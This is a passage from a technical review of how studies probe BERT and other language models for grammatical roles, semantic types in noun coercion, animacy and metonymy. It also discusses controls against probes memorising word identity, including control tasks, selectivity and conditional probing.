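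Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped only nouns that agreed in number and did not belong to a compound or a full name. The resulting sentences are still rough, and a random sample in the paper includes "A hand raises her girl" and "When the inches become a few plants tall". Some are barely grammatical, but that probably makes the task harder, so it does not undermine the high accuracy.

English subjects usually come before objects, and BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so the probes might have learned only that nouns near the beginning of a sentence are subjects. To check this, the researchers trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving none more than two places. This kept each word's rough position but removed most of the grammatical relations. Accuracy stayed high for prototypical nouns but was close to chance for the others, so rough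 position is not enough to identify the role of non-prototypical nouns.

This control works best for long sentences, because moving words by up to two places can reverse the order of the nouns in a short one. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" can become "The chopped onion chef the". The shuffle also destroys simple local cues, such as whether a noun comes just before or just after the verb, so it cannot show that BERT uses anything more abstract than those cues.

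The grammatical subject doesn't always perform the action. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the subject but the lawyer does the saving. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT's vectors for whole sentences. "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which has the opposite meaning, than to the passive sentence with the same meaning. People rated the two sentences with the same meaning as more similar. Classifiers were also trained on ten sentence constructions and tested on two others to see if they could tell whether two sentences agreed about who did what. They mostly scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The information was clearer in BERT's attention weights, where the best single component gave 79%.

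Easier tests give more favourable results. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes on 23,717 sentences to identify the subject, verb and object from newer models' sentence vectors. Nearly all the probes were almost perfect, but their options were limited to fixed lists of 77 nouns and five verbs. Neither study examined the noun's own vector, so they do not contradict the result for swapped sentences. They do suggest that a probe's success with grammatical role may not be good evidence that BERT represents the event.

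### What one word's vector reveals about another

"Pizza" can carry the type that "finished" requires only if information moves from the verb to the noun. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) measured this in sentences of the form "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained a classifier on the vectors of one word, such as the verb, to predict a property of another, such as whether the subject is animate (a living being such as a person or animal). Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

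The researchers chose the words so that a classifier using static vectors performed at chance unless it received the word it had to describe. "Betray" normally has an animate subject, so they also included sentences like "The car betrayed the judge". Otherwise, the classifier could have inferred the answer from the verb alone.

In BERT's last layer, classifiers could detect the subject's animacy and number (singular or plural) from every other word, even "the", though less reliably from the object. They did worse with the subject's gender, at around 75%. Moving the words further apart by adding relative clauses and adjectives made little difference.

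A noun's vector can thus contain semantic information about a different word. However, the classifier had to detect the lexical type of a neighbouring word (that the car is inanimate), not that "betrayed" requires someone animate. Klafka and Ettinger used about 100 target nouns per task and don't describe keeping the test nouns out of the training data, so the classifiers may have partly relied on recognising individual nouns. In a separate test, classifiers used another word's vector to identify the subject from 30 candidates. Their accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%.

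This creates a problem for any probe of contextual type. Suppose a probe outputs "activity" for the vector of "pizza" in "I finished the pizza". The vector may encode that the position requires an activity, or it may contain a trace of the word "finished", from which the probe has learned to infer the label. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raise the same concern about probes in general in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, and they too test how well word vectors can be used to identify neighbouring words.

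BERT might also keep the requirement in the verb's vector. *Does BERT Recognize an Agent?* (Proietti, Lebani and Lenci, 2022) used verb vectors from the larger version of BERT to predict human ratings of the verb's subject and object, such as how likely each was to be aware of taking part in the event. With vectors averaged over each verb's sentences, predictions for a given property correlated with the ratings at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.31 for the best static vectors and −0.07 for random ones. BERT's verb vectors evidently contain some information about the participants a verb takes, but the static vectors contain most of it too, so little of that information depends on BERT's use of context.

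### Representational similarity analysis

A probe can detect information that makes up only a tiny part of a vector, so it is a poor tool for finding out which of two neighbouring words affects the vector more. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, addressed that question with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares two sets of vectors by the distances within each set. If a verb's vector depends heavily on its subject, sentences with similar subjects should have similar verb vectors.

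Their first experiment used 1,863 generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", in which any noun could fill either position. The analysis has five steps:

1. Take BERT's last-layer vector for "is" or "are" in each sentence.
2. Build a comparison vector for each sentence by joining the verb's static vector to the subject's. Build a second set with the other noun ("cars") in place of the subject, and a third with a random noun from outside the sentence.
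3. Draw 200 sentences and compute the dissimilarity of every pair within each set: d(i, j) = 1 − ρ(vᵢ, vⱼ), where ρ is the rank correlation between two vectors. This gives 19,900 dissimilarities per set.
4. Compute the rank correlation between BERT's dissimilarities and those of each comparison set.
5. Repeat this for 100 samples and test whether one comparison set consistently fits better.

They ran the same analysis on sentences with relative clauses and on pronouns. For pronouns, the related noun is the one the pronoun refers to. The table shows the correlations from step 4.

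| Vector studied | Sentences | Related noun | Other noun | Absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" | With a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| "is" or "are" | With a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Reflexive pronoun | "The person believes that the politician loves himself" | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary pronoun | "The person believes that the politician loves him" | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

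The absent noun scores highly because every comparison vector also includes the verb or pronoun, so only the differences within a row matter. In the first row, the subject scores 0.084 higher than an absent noun, and the other noun scores 0.038 higher. Both nouns affect the verb's vector, but the subject affects it more, even though "cars" is closer to the verb. The pronouns provide a check on the effect of position, because "himself" refers to the second noun and "him" to the first.

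Unlike a probe, this method is not trained on labels, so it cannot memorise them. But like counting neighbours, it can miss information that barely affects distances, such as the hard feature in *Representation biases*, which explained only around 5% of the variation in the vectors. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth add that symmetries in a network's inputs can make equivalent networks produce different patterns of similarity (*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, 2026). A low score is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

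Lepori and McCoy also trained a logistic regression classifier to decide whether a word was the subject, using the word's static vector joined to BERT's vector for the verb. It scored 83.2%, about the same as always answering "no". This result is weak evidence about BERT, because logistic regression adds a score for the word to a score for the verb's vector. It therefore ranks "doctors" and "cars" in the same order whatever the verb's vector contains, and cannot check whether a word and a verb's vector belong together.

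For noun types, one could compare BERT's noun vectors with one set of vectors based on lexical type and another based on contextual type. The two sets would be almost identical for the sentences from Chen and Yavaş, so the comparison would need data in which the two types differ much more often.

### From grammatical role to noun type

Chen and Yavaş's dataset is better suited to the design that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. It has 1,410 matching sentences for training a probe and 81 coercion sentences for testing it. If the probe labeled the roaring stadium "location", its answer would match the noun's own type, while "human" would match the type the context requires. Training one probe per layer would show whether the answers shift from noun to context, and at which layers. Chen and Yavaş averaged the last four layers, so their results cannot show this.

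A probe on the input vectors would be the baseline, since its predictions can depend only on the noun. When a test sentence is about a stadium, the matching sentences with "stadium" should stay out of the training data, or the probe might memorize the word's label. The training set would be small, with an average of 141 sentences per type compared with 864 per grammatical role. With only 81 test sentences, a shift between layers would have to be large to be convincing.

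Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on ordinary sentences, which include some non-prototypical nouns, so a probe that relied only on the noun made mistakes during training. Matching sentences include no such exceptions, so a probe trained on them could rely on the noun alone. It would then predict the noun's own type in every coercion sentence, even if the vector also contained the contextual type. That prediction therefore would not show that the contextual type is absent, although a prediction of the contextual type would be evidence that it is present. Adding some coercion sentences to the training data, labelled with their contextual type, would penalize a probe for ignoring the context, but would leave fewer for testing.

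Some evidence suggests that context can change the apparent meaning of a noun even when the training labels belong only to words. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) took BERT's vectors for a word, averaged over many sentences or over groups of similar uses, and trained models to predict from them the properties people associate with that word. They then applied these models to single occurrences. The same noun appeared more agentive (more like something that acts) as a subject than as an object.

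This is closer to semantic type than a grammatical role label is. But nouns for people and animals are often subjects, so their averaged vectors may contain traces of that role. The models could have learned to treat those traces as a sign of agency, and then the result would again be about grammar.

### Where the analogy fails

Word order makes "onion" the subject of "The onion chopped the chef", however absurd the sentence is. The contextual type of "bottle" in "I finished the bottle off in two gulps" is harder to label, because the verb and the rest of the sentence suggest different types and no comparable rule decides between them. If a probe disagrees with the label in such a case, the label may be wrong.

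"Onion" has a grammatical role only within a sentence, so when it is the subject, the expectation that it will be an object is wrong. In "She finished the pizza," however, "pizza" still names a food even though the verb requires an activity. Both types are correct, so a probe that can give only one answer shows which type is easier for it to detect. To find out whether the vector contains both, researchers would need one probe for lexical type and another for contextual type, and both would have to succeed on the same coercion sentences.

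Swapping the nouns changes their roles without changing the words, but "I ate the pizza" and "I finished the pizza" contain different verbs. One could get around this by swapping verbs within a longer sentence:

- "Ann finished the pizza and described the meeting."
- "Ann described the pizza and finished the meeting."

Both sentences contain the same words, but only the first requires an activity in the position of "pizza". If a probe output "activity" for "pizza" more often in the first sentence, the presence of "finished" or "meeting" could not explain the difference. The vector for "pizza" might still encode the nearest verb rather than a type, so the probe would also have to succeed with verbs absent from its training data.

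## What models predict when a noun is hidden, coerced or treated as alive

A classifier trained on BERT's vectors may use information that doesn't affect BERT's predictions. Some researchers therefore study the predictions. They hide a noun and look at the words BERT predicts for the gap, or they measure the probability that a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 assigns to a word. If a context requires a living thing or an activity, the predictions should reflect this, but they don't show where in the model the relevant information is.

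### Substitutes for a machine

Nineteenth-century writers often described machines as if they were alive. Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Living Machines*, used BERT to find such sentences. Their method hides the machine's name and checks whether BERT's guesses are mostly living things:

1. Hide the name, so that "And why should one say that the machine does not live?" becomes "And why should one say that the ___ does not live?"
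2. Take BERT's highest-scoring substitutes, which here include "man", "person", "child" and "king".
3. Find the sense of each substitute in WordNet that best fits the sentence. "Dresser", for example, can be a profession or a piece of furniture.
4. Give substitute i the value aᵢ = 1 if that sense is a living thing and 0 if it is not.
5. Average these values, weighting each by BERT's score pᵢ for the substitute:

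animacy = Σ pᵢaᵢ / Σ pᵢ

If the result is above a threshold, the method classifies the sentence as presenting the machine as alive. This is much like the gap test that Chen and Yavaş carried out by hand, except that BERT fills the gap.

The data consist of 593 sentences from digitised books, containing 13 words for machines, such as "engine" and "locomotive". In 201 of the sentences, the machine is portrayed as alive in some sense. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues used 178 sentences to set the threshold and the number of substitutes, and the other 415 for testing.

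They also tried a version of the gap test on people. Annotators saw 100 sentences with "machine" hidden and chose between "human", "horse" and "machine". They chose "machine" only 62% of the time, although it was the original word in every sentence. Their agreement was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.43 when annotators were asked directly whether the machine was animate, and 0.74 for new sentences with written guidelines. Chen and Yavaş did not report agreement for their gap test. These figures suggest that it could be low for figurative sentences, although ordinary ones are probably easier.

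The table compares the method with classifiers that use BERT. F1 is averaged over the animate and inanimate classes. The last column shows how well each method ranks sentences with animate machines above the rest, where 1 is perfect. The stories are a separate collection of 18,708 sentences in which most nouns have their usual animacy.

| Method | Stories, F1 | Machines, F1 | Machines, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
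| Always the more common answer | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Classifier, noun only | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Classifier, noun and nearby words | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classifier, nearby words only | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| BERT's substitutes, one sentence | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BERT's substitutes, with neighbouring sentences | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the stories, a classifier given only the noun is nearly perfect, because a noun like "daughter" always refers to a living thing. It does much worse on the machines, where BERT's substitutes do better even though the machine's name is hidden from BERT. The comparison favours the substitutes somewhat, since the classifiers were trained mostly on the stories. But the result still shows that BERT's substitutes reflect whether a context calls for a living thing.

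The guesses also depend on what is typical in BERT's training text. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues further trained another version of BERT on books from before 1850. In a sentence that begins "Our sewing machines stood near the wall", that version's top guesses for "machines" were "girls" and "women", whereas ordinary BERT's were "machines" and "tables". The sentence allows both kinds of noun, so the difference reflects who or what usually did the sewing, not a requirement of the sentence.

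### Place names that stand for teams and battles

In "Brown signed with Lorca in Spain", "Lorca" refers to a football club, not the city. *Impact of Target Word and Context on End-to-End Metonymy Detection* tests whether seeing the name helps a classifier recognise such cases. According to its review of earlier work, Li, Vasardani and colleagues found in 2020 that a BERT model did better when they hid the place name during both training and testing.

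The new test used a large collection of Wikipedia text. One classifier used BERT's vector for each word to predict whether the word was literal or stood for an institute, a team, an artifact or an event. Another used only the vectors of the surrounding words. The table gives F1 for each type, with a window of five words for the second classifier.

| What the place name stands for | With the word's own vector | With surrounding vectors only |
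|---|---|---|
| Institute | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Team | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Artifact | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Event | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.61 |

A name can mislead a classifier. In "Virgós graduated from Compostela with a degree in psychology", the first classifier didn't recognise that "Compostela" meant a university, but the second did. According to the study, "Compostela" had several different labels in the training data, and the first classifier relied too much on the name.

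But the two classifiers were also trained differently. The second was trained on only about 15% of the literal words, which makes a classifier more likely to label a word metonymic. When the task was only to separate metonymic words from literal ones, the second classifier found 85% of the metonymic words, compared with 62% for the first. However, only 58% of the words it labelled metonymic were metonymic, compared with 83% for the first. Some of the second classifier's advantage on rare types may therefore come from its training sample. The surrounding vectors may also contain traces of the name, because the study describes withholding the name's vector from the classifier, but not removing the name from the text that BERT reads.

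The first classifier's results are more relevant to what a noun's vector contains. It scored 0.71 at separating metonymic from literal words with BERT's vectors, but only 0.04 with static vectors. BERT's vectors for place names therefore seem to include information from their contexts. This information need not be a type that a verb requires. The words most strongly associated with teams were "club", "fc", "match" and "league", which indicate that a text is about football whether or not a verb requires a team.

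Place names are also a special case, because replacing "Lorca" with another city would leave the sentence metonymic. Replacing a common noun, however, can remove the metonymy. This happens when "customer" replaces "ham sandwich" in "The ham sandwich is waiting for his cheque", so the original noun is an essential clue to the metonymy.

Ghosh and Jiang trained the whole BERT model for the task and tested it on their collection of common nouns. It classified 86.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.4% for always answering "literal". GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 82.6% without such training, using a prompt that asked it to identify the noun's category and then look for a change of category. BERT did worse than the prompted models on kinds of metonymy that were missing from its training data. This suggests that it had learned separate cues for containers, places and so on, rather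 than a general way of detecting a mismatch between a noun and its context.

### Naming the event in "began the book"

Coercion with verbs like "begin", also called logical metonymy, allows a more specific test because the listener can often name the missing event. In *Comparing Probabilistic, Distributional and Transformer-Based Models on Logical Metonymy Interpretation*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2020) gave models a subject, a verb and an object and scored how well the models identified that event. Two of their datasets, with 30 and 36 pairs, require a choice between a typical event and a less typical one. If a chef starts dinner, preparing it is more typical than eating it. With the other two, the researchers compared a model's scores with people's ratings or with how often people suggested each event. For "The architect started the house", people suggested "draw" more often than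 "build".

Four of the models were transformers, the kind of network that BERT belongs to: BERT itself, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. The others used statistics about which words occur together. The simplest chose the event e with the highest value of:

P(e) × P(o | e) × P(s | e)

Here P(e) is the probability of the event verb, and the other two terms are the probabilities of the object o and the subject s given that verb. For "The pianist began the symphony", "play" scores highly because pianists often play things and people often play symphonies.

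The best transformers and some of the older models performed very similarly, and on some datasets they all scored low. BERT's ability to use the whole sentence therefore gave it no clear advantage in 2020. The formula also leaves out "began", and Rambelli and colleagues point to earlier work in which adding the verb made little difference. This is a weakness in the task, because a model can arrive at "play" without detecting that "began" requires an event.

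The task also assumes there is a particular event to name. Gietz and Beekhuizen, in *Remodelling complement coercion interpretation* (2022), tested this with 300 natural sentences containing "begin", "start", "finish", "complete" or "end". Around 19 people responded to each sentence, which had a gap as in "She finished ___ her book", and they could leave the gap empty if no verb seemed to fit. An empty gap was the most common response for 138 of the 300 sentences (46%). Most people left the gap empty in "Lordier began ___ the painting with a very light sketch", but only one of 15 did so in a sentence about an artist who "began ___ a second mural".

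When people did supply verbs, they often disagreed about the word but agreed on the kind of event. For "You have just completed ___ your textured picture", 11 of 15 responses described creation, including "paint", "edit" and "design". Elazar and colleagues had also found disagreement among their workers on coercion sentences, and suggested that people understood the situations differently. Gietz and Beekhuizen argue that people often settle on only a broad kind of event, or on none, and name a specific one because the task requires it.

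They then had BERT fill the gaps in 150 of the sentences. In the first version of the task, BERT always had to name a verb. In the second, it left the gap empty if none of its top five guesses was a verb. In the third, its verb only had to be of the right broad kind (creation, consumption or other). The table divides the sentences by whether people's most common response was an empty gap, a verb that many agreed on, or a verb that fewer agreed on.

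| Task for BERT | All 150 | Empty gap (69) | High agreement (41) | Low agreement (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a verb | 33% | 3% | 73% | 43% |
| Name a verb or leave the gap empty | 49% | 44% | 68% | 40% |
| Name the kind of event or leave the gap empty | 55% | 44% | 63% | 65% |

BERT could use context to tell which event was meant. It predicted "eat" for "finished a piece of stewed rabbit" and "play" for "Annie finishes the piece, lowering the bow". It was much worse at recognising when people would name no event. Always leaving the gap empty would have scored 46% on the second task.

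The last column is the most informative for semantic types. BERT's accuracy there rose from 40% to 65% when it only had to give the right kind of event. The task is easier with fewer possible answers, but many of the errors were clearly near misses. For a sentence about a cartoonist who began a comic strip, BERT gave "draw", while people most often answered "write". A model can therefore have information about an event's type even when it fails to name the event.

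Even a perfect score would reveal little about the noun's vector, because adding the gap changes the sentence. If a model fills the gap with "eating", the sentence becomes "I finished eating the pizza". "Eating" requires a food as its object, and pizza is a food, so the sentence involves no coercion. The vector for "pizza" in that sentence may differ from the one in "I finished the pizza".

*Compositionality and Event Retrieval in Complement Coercion* (Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2025) extended the task from English to Norwegian, which has far less text for models to learn from. A companion study tested 17 models with added context.

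### Do models register the mismatch?

A model might register that "the memo" is an odd object for "began" without being able to say what the secretary began to do. One way to check is to measure surprisal, which is higher the less probable a word is:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Surprisal rises as a word becomes less probable, and a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. In *Measure More, Question More*, Gu (2022) measured surprisal in five versions of GPT-2, using sentences from experiments on human readers. In all five, "the memo" had higher surprisal in "The secretary began the memo" than after "typed" or "read". Two further experiments cast doubt on the apparent explanation, that the models were responding to coercion.

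The first compared "The boy started the puzzle" with "The boy saw the puzzle", where "saw" does not require an event. It also paired both verbs with "the fight", which is an event. Surprisal tended to be higher for "the puzzle" than for "the fight" after either verb. Only the smallest model gave "the puzzle" significantly higher surprisal after "started" than after "saw". The original difference may be because "typed" and "read" make a document more likely than "began" does.

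The second compared "The journalist began the article" with "wrote the article" and the nonsensical "astonished the article". Surprisal was lowest after "wrote", higher after "began" and highest after "astonished". As Gu notes, the models may therefore treat coercion as a mild anomaly. That would be a response to the mismatch, but it would not show that the models infer an activity.

Bonial and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with newer models. They paired sentences in which a container stands for its contents, such as "Mary drained the bottle", with sentences in which contents stand for their container, such as "Mary broke the wine". Linguists expect people to prefer the first kind of coercion. With familiar words, the seven models chose it in 66% to 99% of pairs. With invented nouns such as "glempkit", Qwen3-32B chose it in 85% of pairs and GPT-5.4 in 75%, compared with 94%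 for the human annotators. Four of the other models scored between 49% and 60%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 60 pairs.

These results show that some models share a human preference, even for words absent from their training data. The results are weaker evidence that the models reinterpret the noun, because the two options contain different verbs and different nouns. A model could prefer "sipped the glempkit" to "chipped the tropmir" because sipping is a more likely continuation of its passage.

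The same study tested preemption, in which speakers avoid a plausible expression because they always hear a different one. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but not "the asleep cat". The models mostly avoided such phrases with familiar adjectives. People extend the pattern to invented adjectives, using "asneld" before a noun 62% of the time and comparable words without the initial "a" 88% of the time. No model showed a similar gap, and some preferred the "asneld" type. Yet when tested directly, the models nearly always identified which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep". They did not use this distinction when choosing between sentences, so a failure in prediction doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant category.

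### A peanut in love

Stories can make an inanimate object behave like a person. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) studied how ten left-to-right models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families respond to such stories. They based their tests on experiments that measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word does not fit its context.

In the repetition experiment, each of 60 stories had two versions, one with an ordinary character and one with an object in the same role. In one story, for example, either a sailor or an oar cries and complains of a headache. The object's surprisal was much higher than the character's at first mention but fell sharply afterwards. By the third mention, the difference in people's brain responses had disappeared. Most of the models still had a smaller difference in surprisal, and only the largest model had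 none.

Repetition alone doesn't explain this drop, even though a word that has already appeared in a text is likely to appear again. The context experiment shows this by measuring surprisal at a new word at the end of the story. A girl sits beside a diamond that eats erasers and sings songs, and the diamond is finally described as either "foolish" or "valuable". "Valuable" had the lower surprisal without the story, but after the story "foolish" did, in every model on average and in over 90% of individual stories for the large models.

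A model might still manage this by relying on words such as "told" and "sing" and ignoring the diamond. Hanna and colleagues therefore reduced the context to one verb, in 10,000 sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the probabilities of the next word with those after "The woman began to" (or another human noun) and "The chair began to". Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

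D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) log [A(w) / O(w)]

The sum runs over all possible next words w. A(w) is the probability of w after the human noun, and O(w) is its probability after "The chair spoke and began to". The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In every model, adding "spoke" brought the predictions for the chair closer to those for a human. In the OPT models, the predictions for the chair that "spoke" were closer to those for a human than to those for an ordinary chair.

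The noun still affected the predictions in some sentences. After "The kilt commented and started to", one model's most likely next word was "walk", but after "The telephone sighed and began to" it was "ring". The models' predictions thus depend on both what the noun usually is and how the sentence treats it, the same two factors at issue in "I finished the pizza".

### Why the noun's vector may not hold the answer

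The chair example shows that a model can respond to a contextual type without storing it in the noun's vector. In a left-to-right model, the vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it, so "chair" has the same vector in "The chair spoke and began to" as in "The chair broke". That vector cannot contain anything about speaking. Since "spoke" still changes the predictions, the model must get this information from the vectors of later words.

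In "I finished the pizza", the verb comes before the noun, so even a left-to-right model could add information from "finished" to the vector for "pizza". BERT can do this whichever word comes first, because its attention runs in both directions. But it doesn't have to, because it can predict a hidden word elsewhere in the sentence by drawing on "finished" and "pizza" separately, without first combining them at the noun's position.

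Hiding the noun itself gives somewhat more direct evidence. BERT computes its predictions from the vector at the hidden position, so if it predicts "man" and "person" in place of "machine", that vector must contain information that favours words for living things. But like the masked vectors in the graph study by Chen and Yavaş, these predictions show only what BERT infers when the noun is hidden.

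## Controls for word identity

A probe can label "pizza" as food without detecting anything that foods have in common. BERT's vector for a noun usually reveals which noun it is, and the probe's training data may include many examples of "pizza" labelled as food. The probe can then learn the label for that particular word and give the same answer as a probe that detects a type.

Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, estimated how much memorisation of words affects probing for part of speech. They randomly split their training sentences into two halves and trained a probe on one half. They then compared its accuracy on words that occurred only in that half with its accuracy on words that occurred only in the other. Because the split was random, the two groups of words should be about equally rare and equally hard, so any gap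 in accuracy suggests memorisation.

Their vectors came from a model that translates Czech into English. With static vectors and only 50 training sentences, a linear probe labelled 98.5% of the seen words correctly but only 74.3% of the unseen ones. With contextualised vectors, the gap never exceeded five points, and with 30,000 sentences it disappeared for the linear probe. This is somewhat reassuring, but memorisation may be a bigger problem for noun types. Chen and Yavaş's dataset has only 100 nouns, each with 10 to 16 sentences, so a probe has few words to memorise and many examples of each.

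### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's capacity for memorising directly. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave the word that tag in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define:

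selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They used vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. The table gives results for four probes, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
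| One hidden layer of 10 numbers | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden numbers can learn almost any labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Making the hidden layer much smaller and using less training data each helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and is the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues gave their semantic-class probes a hidden layer of 1,024 numbers, so it was important that they tested on words absent from the training data.

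Selectivity can also change how one compares layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from word identity, which is easier to read there. Similarly, if a probe for noun type did best in BERT's early layers, the reason might be that the word is easiest to recognise in them.

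Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a more theoretical argument for simple probes. Two models can produce identical outputs while using different coordinates for their final vectors, so the choice of coordinates should not affect what a family of probes can detect. Lee and Kondor prove that if the family must also be small, in a precise sense, it has to consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes, the simplest useful case, are a sensible choice for detecting lexical type or contextual type, but they may fail to detect whether the two differ. A difference depends on both types together, so detecting it may require a probe that multiplies numbers in the vector together.

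### Lexical type is already one label per word

Control tasks suit part of speech better than lexical type, but they are controversial even for part of speech. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which is a poor strategy for real language.

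For lexical type, however, a probe can get every answer right by memorising each word's type. Chen and Yavaş chose nouns with a single type, so "pizza" is a food in every sentence, just as a control task might label it a mood in every sentence. A probe that memorises will therefore do equally well on the real task and the control task.

With 100 nouns, even a linear probe could probably learn an arbitrary label for each one, because it can usually fit any labels to 100 distinct points in 768 dimensions. Its accuracy might be nearly 100% on both the real types and random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, would be about zero. BERT's vectors could still contain types. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends control tasks but says that low selectivity leaves it unclear what information the probe has used.

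Selectivity can also be misleading when comparing probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. But the model's vectors already contain the word's identity, which is most of what the task requires.

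Held-out nouns would test lexical type better. One could train a probe on 99 of the nouns, test it on every sentence containing the remaining one, and repeat this for all 100. A probe that has never seen "pizza" cannot have memorised its label, so it can succeed only if the vector for "pizza" resembles those of other foods in a way the probe has learned to detect. A control task adds little here, because accuracy on random labels would fall to chance for unseen words.

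Rosa and colleagues point out that testing only on unseen words has a drawback, because in ordinary text these words are mostly rare. This is less of a problem when researchers choose the nouns, since they can hold out "pizza" as easily as "kebab". They should also remove training sentences that contain "pizza" even when the probe is trained on another noun's vector. In "The student ate pizza in the classroom", the vector for "student" may contain some information about "pizza", so the word would not be entirely new to the probe.

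The small number of nouns limits what such a test can show. The dataset has only six mood nouns, so a probe tested on one of them would have to learn the type from the other five. As with the entropy comparisons, the margin of error should be based on the 100 nouns, because the 1,589 sentences are not independent.

Contextual type varies between sentences with the same noun, so one could use a more useful control and shuffle the contextual types among those sentences. A probe that relied only on the noun would do equally well before and after the shuffle. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control. Its probes could have exploited a vector's position in a chain of reasoning steps, so one of its controls shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. To check for memorised verbs, one could give each verb a random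 label and train a probe to predict it from the noun's vector. If the probe succeeded, the noun's vector would contain enough information about the verb for a probe to predict contextual type by memorising verbs.

### What the vector adds once the noun is known

Researchers often compare a probe on the model's vectors with a probe on a baseline, such as the word's static vector, by subtracting one accuracy from the other. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can mislead, because the model's vector and the baseline may each contain information the other lacks, and the difference in accuracy combines both effects.

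The labelled sentences from BookCorpus provide an extreme example. A baseline that always answers with the noun's own type gets the contextual type right in 93.6% of them. A vector could, hypothetically, encode the contextual type in all 97 mismatch sentences but in none of the 1,410 matching ones, where a probe would have to guess among ten types. The probe would then be right in about 238 of 1,507 sentences, or 16%. Subtracting the baseline gives −78 points, even though the vector contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

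Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

gain = Perf([B; v]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the baseline, v is the vector under study, and the brackets mean that the two are joined end to end. In the second probe, zeros replace v. Perf is any measure of performance, such as accuracy. Since both probes include B, the gain measures only what v adds to it. In the example, the gain could be as much as 6.4 points, because the first probe could use the noun's own type for the matching sentences and v for the rest.

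Researchers can also measure a probe's performance in bits, using the probability it gives to the correct answer. Suppose every noun appears equally often in contexts that require a food and contexts that require an activity. Someone who knows only the noun has to give each type a probability of one half, which leaves an uncertainty of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If adding the noun vector raises the probability of the correct type to 0.9 in every sentence, the uncertainty falls to −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, a gain of about 0.85 bits out of a possible 1.

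Hewitt and colleagues used this measure with linear probes. For coarse parts of speech, ELMo's first layer scored 0.20 bits and its second 0.16 with ordinary subtraction, but conditional probing narrowed the gap to 0.22 against 0.20. In RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mainly what was already available from the word itself, while information from context lasts much longer. For names and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

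For contextual type, the baseline B could be BERT's input vector for the noun, which is the same in every sentence. The gain would then measure how much the contextualised vector adds to what the noun alone predicts about the type its sentence requires. The method can't measure lexical type if the nouns are the same in training and testing, because the baseline alone then gives the right answer every time and the gain is zero whatever BERT's vectors contain.

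A large gain for contextual type could still come from information about the verb in the noun vector, the kind of shortcut that Kunz and Kuhlmann warn about. Adding the verb to the baseline does not solve this. If "finish" always has the label "activity" in the data, the verb determines the contextual type just as the noun determines the lexical type, and the gain is again zero.

### Reconstructing the vector from features

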